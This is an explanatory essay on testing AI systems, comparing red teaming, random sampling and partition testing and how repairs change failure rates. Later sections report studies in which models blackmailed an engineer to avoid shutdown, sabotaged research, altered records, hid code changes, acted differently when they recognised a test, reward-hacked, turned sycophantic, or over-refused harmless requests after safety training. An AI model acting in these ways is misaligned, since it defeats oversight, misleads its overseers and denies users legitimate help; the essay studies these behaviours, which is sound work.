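If testers knew the input most likely to make a system fail, the probability of failure on that input would be an upper limit on the system's failure rate, however its use changed. In practice, they know only the worst input they have found, and others may be worse. For a general chatbot, the highest probability of failure is probably close to 1 anyway, which makes the limit useless.

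The idea works better for a particular weakness, such as the billing assistant's trouble with foreign-currency refunds. A tester who found it beforehand could have warned the company, even without predicting that the company would expand abroad. But a red team that thinks like a thief would have had little reason to check refund arithmetic.

Bullwinkel and colleagues criticize most AI safety research for assuming hostile intent and overlooking accidental failures. They think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who never asked for it. Their team has played users who were grieving or thinking of self-harm. It also looks for harms that no benchmark yet covers, such as scams that a persuasive model could run by voice. Adversaries with a brief this broad can plausibly stand in for unforeseen use.

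### Skill, budget and access

People who favour adversarial testing generally accept that it produces examples but cannot measure how often users will meet them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has called red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. The paper also questions whether attack success rates from different tests can be compared.

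The examples a team finds also depend on its expertise, languages, culture, tools and access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so their team needed specialists for some tests. The team also tested one family of Microsoft models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Safety training in English carried over surprisingly well, but the team could not say whether this would hold for languages with less training data. Automation lets a team try many more attacks for the same money. Some methods require access to a model's inner workings, which most commercial developers do not share with outsiders.

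Even experts can miss a flaw for years. Anderson and Needham discuss two published security protocols, each only a few messages long, whose serious errors went unnoticed for 12 and 17 years. "It is hard to simulate the behaviour of the devil", they write. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that red teams have also missed faults in general-purpose AI models. It adds that developers do most of this testing and that the testers do not always represent the public, so when a red team finds nothing, the reason may be the team's limits more than the system's strength.

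## The case for dividing the inputs and testing every part

A red team tests the weaknesses its members think of, and a random sample mostly covers what users ask most often, so either method can leave a whole class of requests untested. Partition testing divides the inputs into classes and tests each one at least once, even where nobody suspects a problem.

Hamlet and Taylor criticize the method but describe its appeal well. Testers can base classes on the specification, the code, the project's history or a programmer's private worries, and then combine them. For the billing assistant, five types of dispute, four languages and three kinds of account would make 60 classes, such as refund disputes in Spanish on a business account. Bugs plausibly come from unlikely combinations like this one, which the product's developers may not have considered.

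### If every input in a class behaved alike

Hamlet and Taylor call a class homogeneous if the program either passes on every input in it or fails on every one. A single test then shows whether the program handles the whole class. If all 60 billing classes were homogeneous, 60 conversations, one from each class, would show which kinds of request the assistant can handle.

They use a small program to show why testers can't count on this. The program reads three lengths and reports whether they form an equilateral, isosceles or scalene triangle. Suppose testers group the inputs by both the correct answer and the program's answer. Every group is then homogeneous. But the program is correct only if every mismatched group, such as equilateral triangles labeled isosceles, is empty. Testers who knew which groups were empty would already know whether the program worked, so they would have no reason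 to test it.

Real classes contain both cases that pass and cases that fail. When software passes a partition test and then fails in use, it has failed on an untested case from the same class as one that passed. Testers therefore run several cases from each class, usually picked at random. A language model can also pass on a prompt once and fail on it the next time, so even a class with only one prompt may not be homogeneous.

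### Random tests came surprisingly close

The case for partition testing depends partly on how much more often it finds a failure than the same number of random tests would. If a system fails on a share θ of inputs, the chance that n random tests find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)^n

If testers instead run ni tests in class i, where the failure rate is θi, the chance is

1 − ∏(1 − θi)^ni, multiplied over all the classes.

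Each factor in the product is the chance that all the tests in one class pass. The two formulas are comparable when the ni add up to n. They are linked because θ is the average of the class failure rates, weighted by how often a random input falls in each class.

*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two books from the late 1970s. *The Art of Software Testing* called random testing probably the poorest method of all, while the other book recommended it for a program's final test. *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) compared the methods by simulation. Each simulated program had 25 or 50 classes of inputs, with one test in each class. A class had a 2 percent chance of a failure rate above 98 percent; otherwise, its failure rate was below 5 percent.

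The bad classes were almost homogeneous, which should have favoured partition testing, but it did only slightly better than random testing. 32 random tests were as good as 25 partitioned ones, and running seven extra random tests may well take less work than working out 25 classes.

Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they varied almost everything in the simulation, including the number of classes, the tests per class and the share of bad classes. In all these variations, random testing was at least 80 percent as effective as testing every class. The figure fell to 77 percent only in a later variant, in which they made the failure-prone classes less likely to be sampled.

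Simple arithmetic helps explain the narrow margin. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, one that always fails and 999 that never do. Testing each class once is certain to find the failure, while 1,000 random tests find it with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 percent. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that this gap is about the largest advantage partition testing can have over random testing when classes are equally common and each gets one test.

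Partition testing's advantage can be much larger when some classes are rare. In another simulation, random testing rarely drew inputs from 24 of the 25 classes, and the overall failure rate was low. Partition testing was clearly better if each rare class had at least a 1 percent chance of failing on all its inputs. If that chance was only 0.1 percent, random testing did better, because partition testing spent nearly all its tests on rare classes that worked.

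Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing helps only by putting more tests where failures are likely, and that homogeneity within each part matters much less than people had assumed. They proposed a method close to adversarial selection, called "suspicion testing", which concentrates tests on parts of a program that have failed before, that the least experienced programmer wrote, or that make a designer uneasy.

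Partition testing can also help testers who have no idea where a system is weak, if they know which failures would do the most harm. In the earlier example, pocket C contained usable weapon instructions and came up in one conversation in 10 million. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 asks about weapons and that 1 percent of those fall in pocket C. About 300 tests drawn from the weapons conversations would then have a 95 percent chance of finding the failure. Drawing from all conversations would take about 30 million tests to reach the same chance. The testers would need a way to pick out the weapons conversations, but they wouldn't need to guess what made the assistant answer them. Hamlet and Taylor themselves call partition testing the only way to attack catastrophic failures, which may otherwise be discovered too late.

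### Dividing a hundred tests between two classes

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used mathematical analysis instead of simulations. Partition testing does best when the division groups the failing inputs into one class, because a single test there is then likely to fail. It does worst, and can be many times less effective than random testing, when failing inputs are spread thinly over large classes that receive too few tests.

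The billing assistant can illustrate both cases. Foreign-currency refunds make up 1 percent of its conversations, and it gets 20 percent of them wrong. Suppose it also gets 0.1 percent of all other conversations wrong, so the overall failure rate is about 0.3 percent. The company can run at most 100 tests. The last column of the table shows the results for the same overall failure rate when every failure is in the common class.

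| How the company picks 100 tests | Chance of finding a failure when refunds are weak | Chance when all failures are in the common class |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 99 common, 1 refund | 27.5% | 25.9% |
| 50 common, 50 refund | over 99.9% | 14.0% |

An equal split is almost certain to succeed if refunds are the weak spot. If they aren't, it wastes half the tests and does much worse than random testing. Splitting the tests 99 to 1, in proportion to use, does a little better than random testing if refunds are the weak spot and equally well if they aren't.

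This is an example of a general theorem that Chen and colleagues call the proportional sampling result. If testers allot tests in proportion to class size, the chance of finding at least one failure is never lower than with random testing, wherever the failures are. The proof is short. Let pi be the size of class i as a share of the whole, so that it receives n × pi tests. The chance that every test passes is then

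[∏(1 − θi)^pi]^n

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the class pass rates. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average with the same weights, which is 1 − θ. So the chance that every partitioned test passes is at most (1 − θ)^n, which is the chance that every random test passes. The two chances are equal when all the classes have the same failure rate.

Chen and colleagues measure the size of a class by the number of different inputs in it. The same algebra works with each class's share of use, as in the billing example, if testers draw the cases within each class as users would enter them. Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000) point out in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* that testers need only the relative sizes of the classes, which they can estimate from a sample.

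Every way of allotting the tests except proportional sampling does worse than random testing for some possible program, as the equal split does in the last column. Proportional sampling is therefore the only safe choice for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, but it guarantees only that they do no worse than with random testing. Chen and colleagues describe a trial on published programs with planted errors, in which proportional sampling with equal-sized classes raised the chance of finding a failure by 7.5 percent on average and 27 percent at most.

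Simeon Ntafos, who helped start the debate, objected that proportional sampling makes a strong method imitate a weak one and may require an enormous number of tests. With 100 tests, a class that makes up 0.1 percent of use should receive a tenth of a test. Chen and colleagues suggest giving every class one test and then adding tests, one at a time, to whichever class has the fewest for its size. This approximates the theorem's condition but loses the strict guarantee. They also reply that partition testing isn't always the stronger method, and that proportional sampling still covers small classes that random testing could easily miss. In the billing example, 100 random tests have a 37 percent chance of including no foreign-currency refund.

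Proportional sampling is too cautious for testers who know something about the system. Leung and colleagues describe a related theorem for testers who can rank the classes by failure rate, even if they don't know the rates themselves. If they test the classes with higher failure rates at least as intensively as those with lower ones, they also never do worse than random testing. A company could therefore safely move tests to foreign-currency refunds if it correctly believed them to be harder than other requests, but it would do worse than random testing if it had the order backwards.

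Other researchers argued that the early comparisons were unfair to partition testing. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) reports that some earlier conclusions that it was inefficient were wrong. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, showed that treating the failure rates as known in advance biases the comparison toward random testing. When testers are unsure of the rates but have no reason to expect one class of inputs to fail more often than another, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure, where k is the number of classes.

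Such a large advantage is possible when the classes differ greatly in size. Suppose one of 25 classes accounts for nearly all use, and each class independently has a 1 percent chance of being broken throughout. Nearly all of 25 random tests will fall in the big class, so together they have only slightly more than a 1 percent chance of finding a failure. Testing each class once raises that chance to about 22 percent. Unequal classes seem to describe a general-purpose assistant better than equal ones, since a few kinds of request probably dominate its traffic. But most of the failures found this way would be in rarely used classes, so fixing them may do little to make the system more reliable.

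Testers can get some of the benefit of partition testing without defining classes. Chen and colleagues describe adaptive random testing, in which a program draws several random candidates and runs the one least like the cases already tested. Failing inputs often lie close together, so a test near one that passed is less likely to reveal a failure. In nine of the 12 programs in a trial, this method needed clearly fewer tests to find the first failure, up to 50% fewer. It made little difference in the other three, where the failures were scattered.

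### How much time a systematic test can take

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much extra time per test a good partition justifies. They favored partition testing by assuming an ideal method that has perfectly homogeneous classes and tests each class exactly once. A random tester ignores the classes and so tests some of them several times. A random test takes one unit of time, while a systematic test takes c units because it includes the time needed to work out the classes.

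In their analysis, confidence is the share of all inputs in classes tested at least once. If no test has failed, the program must work on that share of inputs. This measure differs from the confidence level of a statistical interval.

Random testing builds confidence quickly at first, then more slowly as more of its tests fall in classes already tested. Suppose the inputs are divided into 100 equal classes and each systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 80 units of time, random testing covers 55 percent of the inputs and systematic testing covers 40 percent. Both reach 80 percent after about 160 units, and systematic testing is ahead from then on.

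A tester who wants to reach confidence x should therefore use the systematic method only if it is fast enough. Böhme and Paul put an upper limit on its cost:

c ≤ 1/(e × x × (1 − x)), where e is about 2.718.

For 90 percent confidence, an ideal systematic test can take at most about 4.1 times as long as a random test, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic test must take no more than 41. The limit is often lower. When all classes are the same size, for example, the methods break even at about 26 milliseconds. At 99 percent confidence the formula gives a factor of 37, but the break-even factor in the simulations was never above 7. Real systematic methods have imperfect classes, so their tests probably need to be even faster.

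Very unequal class sizes again changed the result when the goal was to find errors. In a simulation with a few huge classes and many tiny ones, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Each systematic test could take up to 100 times as long as a random one, and systematic testing would still find as many errors in the same total time. The simulation placed errors mostly in small classes, which made random testing look worse. Böhme and Paul suggest starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once random tests find new classes too slowly.

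The formula is for programs that always give the same result for the same input, so it doesn't apply directly to language models. The cost ratio is still useful. Running and checking a test of ordinary software often takes only milliseconds, and any analysis of the program may multiply that time. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to judge a medical answer, spending another five minutes writing a question for a chosen class adds only a quarter to the total time. Partition testing therefore seems to add proportionally less work for AI systems when judging the answers takes most of the time.

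### Harm categories and groups of users

AI evaluators use partitions under other names. A harm taxonomy, for example, lists kinds of harm, such as weapons, fraud, self-harm and breaches of privacy, and a safety test can include prompts for each. The deception audit by Fogliato and colleagues divided its scenarios into 24 combinations of behaviour and situation. This ensured that every combination was tested, but five scenarios per combination are too few to judge how a model behaves in each. A model that fails 20 percent of the time in one combination still has about a one in three chance of passing all five.

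A taxonomy also sorts requests by the harm they could do, but a model's failures may depend on something else. A model might refuse weapons questions in English but answer them in a language it learned from less data. Testers who wrote all their weapons prompts in English would wrongly conclude that the whole category was safe. They could follow Hamlet and Taylor's advice and combine each harm category with conditions they distrust, such as rare languages or very long conversations. Categories can also overlap. For example, a scam that steals account details is both fraud and a breach of privacy. The theorems about proportional sampling assume that each input belongs to exactly one class, and Chen and colleagues say researchers have made little progress on overlapping classes.

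Testers must also decide how many cases each category deserves. Sampling in proportion to use would give weapons almost none. Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos that, when no failures turn up, testers best limit the possible harm from failures by allocating cases in proportion to each category's share of use multiplied by the harm a failure there would cause.

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is about weapons, and a failure there is a million times as harmful as a failure elsewhere. Multiplying frequency by harm gives 10 for weapons and about 1 for everything else, so about ten in every eleven tests should concern weapons. If the failure is only a thousand times as harmful, weapons should get about one test in a hundred. The allocation depends almost entirely on a judgement about severity, which testing cannot provide.

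After a test, evaluators can also divide the results by type of user, language or task to see whether any group is badly served despite a good average. The billing company could use this breakdown to predict how much its failure rate would rise if it expanded abroad, which it could not do from the overall average alone.

The groups that most need their own failure rate are often the ones with the least data. A random sample of 4,000 billing conversations would contain only about 40 foreign-currency refunds. If the AI failed on eight of them, the estimated failure rate would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 8 to 32 percent. The company would have strong evidence of a problem without knowing its size very precisely. Testing more of these refunds would narrow the interval, but the company would have to weight the results before combining them into an overall rate.

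### Weak groups that may be chance

An analyst who compares enough groups will probably find one that looks bad by chance. With 41 independent comparisons and the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88 percent. This is a serious problem for programs that automatically search test results for groups with high error rates.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, developed a procedure called JANUS to check such patterns before anyone reports them. The analyst first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the test cases into two sets. In the first set, JANUS compares the error rates of cases with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the cases and repeats the comparison, which shows how large a gap can arise by chance. Properties with gaps well above the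 shuffled ones are tested on the second set, where the same group must again have the higher error rate, by at least 10 percentage points.

The researchers first tried this on a task with a known weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to find codes in documents full of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code and others needed three. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly, but its error rate was 65 percent on the questions with three lookups and 7.5 percent on those with one. JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five reflected the planted difficulty with long chains of lookups, and the sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late in the tables.

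JANUS confirmed no weak groups in samples from two public benchmarks. The model got 84 of 150 questions right on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. SliceLine, an automatic search program, had found groups in both that seemed weak, including some in LongBench v2 with error rates of 85 to 93 percent. In a separate analysis, the gap for one LongBench pattern shrank from 36 points in the first set of cases to 5 points in the second.

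These results are good evidence that a group that stands out in a small test may do so by chance, but they are weak evidence that the model performed evenly on the benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues simulated tests of the same sizes, each with one real pattern. When the gap was 5 to 15 points, JANUS confirmed the pattern less than 10 percent of the time. To be confirmed about 80 percent of the time, a gap had to be about 37 points in a test the size of the MuSiQue sample and 47 points in one the size of the LongBench sample.

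JANUS also had no clear advantage over older statistics. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction for multiple comparisons, confirmed the same six patterns in the table task and none on the benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the LongBench errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5 percent of runs, compared with 1.4 percent for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using more shuffled comparisons reduced the false alarms.

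Better statistics cannot make up for too few cases. An evaluator would need nearly 400 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 40 and 50 percent, even when making only one comparison, chosen in advance. The benchmark samples had 150 and 115 cases across all groups. Evaluators who care about a particular group therefore need to name it before the test and collect enough cases from it, since a search afterwards will reliably find only very large gaps.

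## Does finding more failures make the released system safer?

Companies usually try to fix the failures they find before release. People who favour adversarial selection expect this to make the product safer, because their tests find more failures to fix. People who favour random sampling reply that the gain in safety depends on which failures are found. Frankl and colleagues worked out when each side is right. Their model calculates the delivered failure probability, which is the chance of failure after the repairs, whereas most earlier comparisons used the chance that a test would find at least one failure.

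### What remains after the repairs

Suppose a system has several failure pockets that do not overlap. Pocket i has failure rate qi and detection rate di, and testers run T tests. As soon as one test lands in a pocket, developers remove the whole pocket. A pocket survives only if every test misses it, which happens with probability (1 − di)^T. If it survives, it still contributes qi to the system's failure probability. Adding up the pockets gives the expected result:

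failure-seeking tests: Σ qi(1 − di)^T  
random tests: Σ qi(1 − qi)^T

The second formula is the first with di equal to qi, because random tests land in a pocket as often as users do.

With a single pocket, failure-seeking tests do better if d is larger than q. If each one costs 50 times as much as a random test, d must exceed about 50 times q. With several pockets, failure-seeking tests are sure to do better if they have the higher detection rate in every pocket. Frankl and colleagues think testers usually trust their intuition because they believe it gives them this advantage in every pocket, which they call a very strong assumption.

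An example shows what can happen when it is false. Suppose there are two classes of input with one pocket in each. Users almost never reach pocket 1, which has a failure rate of 0.00001, but one in five of the testers' cases for its class lands there. Pocket 2 has a failure rate of 0.001, and the testers' cases for its class land in it no more often than random ones would. The testers run 1,000 tests, 500 for each class.

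| | Failure-seeking tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one failure | almost 100% | 64% |
| Chance of missing pocket 1 | almost 0% | 99% |
| Chance of missing pocket 2 | 61% | 37% |
| Expected failure probability after repairs | 0.00061 | 0.00038 |

The failure probability before testing was 0.00101. On average, the failure-seeking tests reduced it by about 40 percent and the random tests by about 63 percent, even though the random testers had a one in three chance of finding no failures.

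Sensible testers could avoid this particular loss, but only because pocket 1 is the sole distraction. They would probably find it within the first few tests, and if they then moved the remaining tests to the other class, they would leave about 0.00037, slightly less than the random testers leave.

### The debugger's nightmare

Frankl and colleagues use the phrase "debugger's nightmare" for testing that keeps finding and fixing failures but barely improves the system. Suppose one pocket has a failure rate in use of 0.001 and 199 others each have a rate of one in 10 million. Each test case has a 0.0005 probability of landing in each of the 200 pockets, so at first one test in ten fails and the testers keep finding new failures to fix.

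After 1,000 tests, these testers will have removed about 79 pockets, but there is still a 61 percent chance that they have missed the only one that matters. The expected failure probability is then 0.00062. Random testers would remove less than one pocket on average but leave a lower expected failure probability of 0.00039, so a manager who judged the teams by their number of repairs would reward the one that left the system less safe.

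Testers who could choose how to divide their effort would never give a pocket a higher detection rate than one that users reach more often. If they could run only one test, they should aim it at the largest pocket. With more tests, smaller and smaller pockets become worth looking for too. Real testers do not know where the pockets are, but they often have some idea of how common a kind of request is. Frankl and colleagues advise them to be wary of any technique that consistently finds problems in rare kinds of request.

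The average result can also look better while the chance of meeting a safety target falls. In another of their examples, a system has one pocket with a failure rate of 0.01 and five with failure rates of 0.001 each. To bring the total down from 0.015 to 0.01, the developers must remove either the large pocket or all five small ones. The failure-seeking testers run one test in each of six classes. Their tests hit each small pocket half the time, 500 times its failure rate, but hit the large one only one time in a hundred.

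These testers have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9 percent for six random tests, and they leave a lower average failure probability (0.0124 against 0.0144). But they reach the target only 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent for random testing, because they usually miss at least one of the small pockets and get only one attempt at the large one.

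### When seeking failures works better

Conversely, random tests can be more likely to find a failure and still leave a worse system. Suppose there are 20 classes with one pocket in each. The first pocket has a failure rate of 0.001, and one in 20 of the testers' cases for its class lands in it. The other 19 pockets each have a failure rate of 0.0001, and the testers' cases almost always miss them.

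After 400 tests, 20 in each class, random testing has a 69 percent chance of having found a failure and failure-seeking testing has a 64 percent chance. But the released system's failure probability is lower after failure-seeking testing (0.00226) than after random testing (0.00250), because failure-seeking tests are more likely to have removed the largest pocket. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests, when the failure probability is 0.00193. After 10,000 tests, it is 0.0007 with random testing but still 0.0019 with failure-seeking testing, which cannot find the small pockets.

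Frankl and colleagues admit that they had to adjust this example carefully to get the result, and that the difference at 400 tests is negligible in practice. But the example shows that which method is better can change during testing. Testers cannot tell when this happens, because it depends on pockets they have not found.

Failure-seeking has a much larger advantage over random sampling when the remaining failures are very rare. Suppose developers have fixed pocket A, the mild one in the earlier example of an assistant with three pockets. The failure probability falls from about one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, so 10,000 more random conversations would have only a 10 percent chance of revealing a failure. A red team that reached pocket B, the dangerous drug doses, once in 1,000 attempts would almost certainly find it in 10,000 attempts.

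Random testing quickly becomes less useful as pockets get rarer. If a pocket has a very small probability q, T random tests find it with probability of about T × q, and removing it lowers the failure probability by q. The expected improvement is therefore about T × q². If the pocket is ten times rarer, the expected improvement is a hundred times smaller with random testing, but only ten times smaller with a red team whose detection rate stays the same.

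Frankl and colleagues therefore regard searching for failures as the only option that offers some hope of improving a system that already fails very rarely. The search may still find nothing, or only groups of failures so rare that removing them is pointless.

The model also treats each failure rate as fixed, although attackers can make a rare pocket common. If an AI system has determined attackers, some of the 79 repairs in the nightmare could be worth making.

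### Fixing a language model

The model assumes that testers notice every failure, that any two teams repair it the same way, and that the repair removes exactly one pocket without causing new failures. Frankl and colleagues considered identical repairs unrealistic even for ordinary software. How a tester chose a case can affect what they think went wrong, and the resulting repair may remove only the part of a pocket that lies in the class under test.

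This matters more for language models. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but AI developers usually respond to a failure by training the model further on examples of better behaviour. That training changes numbers throughout the model, and nobody can tell from those changes which inputs will now get different answers.

Incomplete repairs can change which method leaves the system safer. In the two-pocket example, random testing left 0.00038 if every repair was complete. If each repair removed only half of its pocket, and later tests did not lead developers to remove the rest, random testing would leave about 0.00069, which is worse than the 0.00061 left by failure-seeking tests with complete repairs. How well developers can repair a failure may therefore matter as much as which failures the testers find.

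### Training on near-copies of a failed test

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail several attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

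The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation very similar to the one in the tests and did not give in. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 percent. But training on close copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader automated audits.

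Training worked better with another set of examples, in which a user asked the AI for advice about an ethical dilemma and the AI faced no temptation itself. This training matched the best result on the original tests with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. This is good evidence that two repairs can look equally successful on the failed test but differ a lot elsewhere.

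Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it. In the terms of the model, the repair lowers the pocket's detection rate much more than its failure rate. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such near-copies, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models also differ in other ways.

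Anthropic later tested leading models in a wider range of simulated workplaces and found four other kinds of failure, including altering records and hiding a code change. By then, the original blackmail tests had become a poor indicator of which problems remained.

### Repairs that carry over to new failures

Variety in the failures used for training seems to make a large difference. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test ways of retraining small language models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour. One was following prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or other material the model reads.

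When the agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2.0 percent on one and widened it by 11.9 percent on the other. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, three teams of agents each raised scores on their own benchmark, but their best methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on the benchmarks they had not used.

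The agents did much better when they had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top method then improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The repairs generally also worked in simulated conversations of several turns and on larger models. This is strong evidence that retraining can fix failures beyond the examples used in it, at least in small models and for behaviour that researchers already know how to measure.

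OpenAI found something similar on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one AI model to invent prompt injections and used its attacks to train another, GPT-5.6. They left the strongest attacks, several whole datasets and every attack on coding tasks out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these groups, and as many as 89 percent in one. Wallace and colleagues say that models trained on small sets of attacks quickly learn to resist those patterns but remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

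These results weaken the argument from the debugger's nightmare, which rests on the assumption that fixing a rarely used pocket does nothing for the others. If retraining on a hundred strange failures also makes the model more reliable on ordinary requests, it helps users even if they would never have met any of those failures. But a red team that finds a hundred versions of the same trick probably helps much less in this way than one that finds ten different tricks.

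### Failures caused by the repair

Retraining can also damage behavior that was fine before. In the experiments with automated researchers, the most common side effect was that the model refused harmless requests. In the HarmBench experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse too much. The rejected methods had closed 80.1 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 28.6 percent for the accepted ones. In the worst cases, a model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58 percent.

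Refusals like these can easily outnumber the failures a repair prevents, because harmless requests make up most of use. In the assistant with a million conversations a day, removing the dangerous drug doses would prevent ten failures a day. If the retraining also made the assistant refuse one more harmless request in 10,000, the new refusals would add about 100 failures a day. The repair would still be worthwhile if a dangerous dose is much worse than a needless refusal, but the delivered failure probability would rise.

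A repair can also make other kinds of harmful behaviour worse. Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers to related inputs. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven versions of it to 108 models that had learned to misbehave in various ways. It generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored, but it increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

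Such trade-offs do not seem inevitable. In a week-long run on a larger model, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. Of 340 retrained versions, 116 improved on all ten, and only two became clearly worse on any. Safety again conflicted mainly with helpfulness. The safest version scored 48 on the combined measure but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored only 22.

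### When a repaired model passes the test

The assumption that testers notice every failure is especially doubtful after a repair. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects. They then tried to repair the model with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The bad answers almost disappeared on a standard set of questions. But when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, the model gave bad answers about ten times as often, or 0.41 percent of the time.

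The repair reduced misbehaviour in both settings, and 0.41 percent is a low rate. The experiment was also artificial, since developers do not normally set out to teach a model insecure coding. But it shows that after a repair, the remaining misbehaviour can be confined to inputs that resemble the original bad training data, which testers who reuse their old questions will not try.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they act. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, but some rare, serious failures remained.

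Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and worked with OpenAI on the study, found that the models also mentioned being tested more often after the training. The share of cases with such a remark rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. In further experiments on o3, reasoning about being tested made covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement may vanish when the model believes the situation is real. Most test cases contained no such remark, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

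*OpenAI and Apollo Research Find Scheming Across Leading AI Models*, from the news site Particle.news, reports that the same approach reduced deception only by about half in scenarios meant to represent real use of ChatGPT. The two figures may not measure exactly the same behaviour, but a developer who relied on the larger reduction would expect about a thirtieth of the problem to remain after release, while users might still encounter about half of it.

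## Which tests predict how often a released model misbehaves?

Developers can find out which tests predict a released model's behaviour by recording forecasts before they see that behaviour, then checking them against real conversations. OpenAI did this for several versions of ChatGPT and published the results in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). It made one set of forecasts from randomly sampled conversations and another from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

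### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is nearly ready for release. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and delete everything after each one. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add anything important to their list and finalize the grading instructions for each item. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, then labels the answers, and the share of answers it flags for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast rate. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to GPT-5.4's real answers.

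In the notation of the earlier sections, the two rates are

forecast = Σ Qold(t) · e(t)  
actual rate = Σ Qnew(t) · e(t)

where Qold and Qnew are the operational profiles under GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and e(t) is the chance that GPT-5.4 misbehaves when it answers conversation t. The forecast will be good if people use the two models in similar ways and if GPT-5.4 behaves in the simulation as it would in ChatGPT. The method replaces only one answer per conversation and so leaves out users' reactions to it, but in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

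The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's models, which reason before they answer. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers used only conversations whose users allowed OpenAI to learn from them, and excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and some others. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

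The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

OpenAI ran the study on its own models and private data, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Registering the forecasts publicly reduces the risk that the researchers adjusted them to fit the results. But the forecast and the "actual" rate both count answers flagged by the same AI grader, so if the grader misses some kind of deception in both sets of answers, the forecast will still look accurate.

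### The rival prompts

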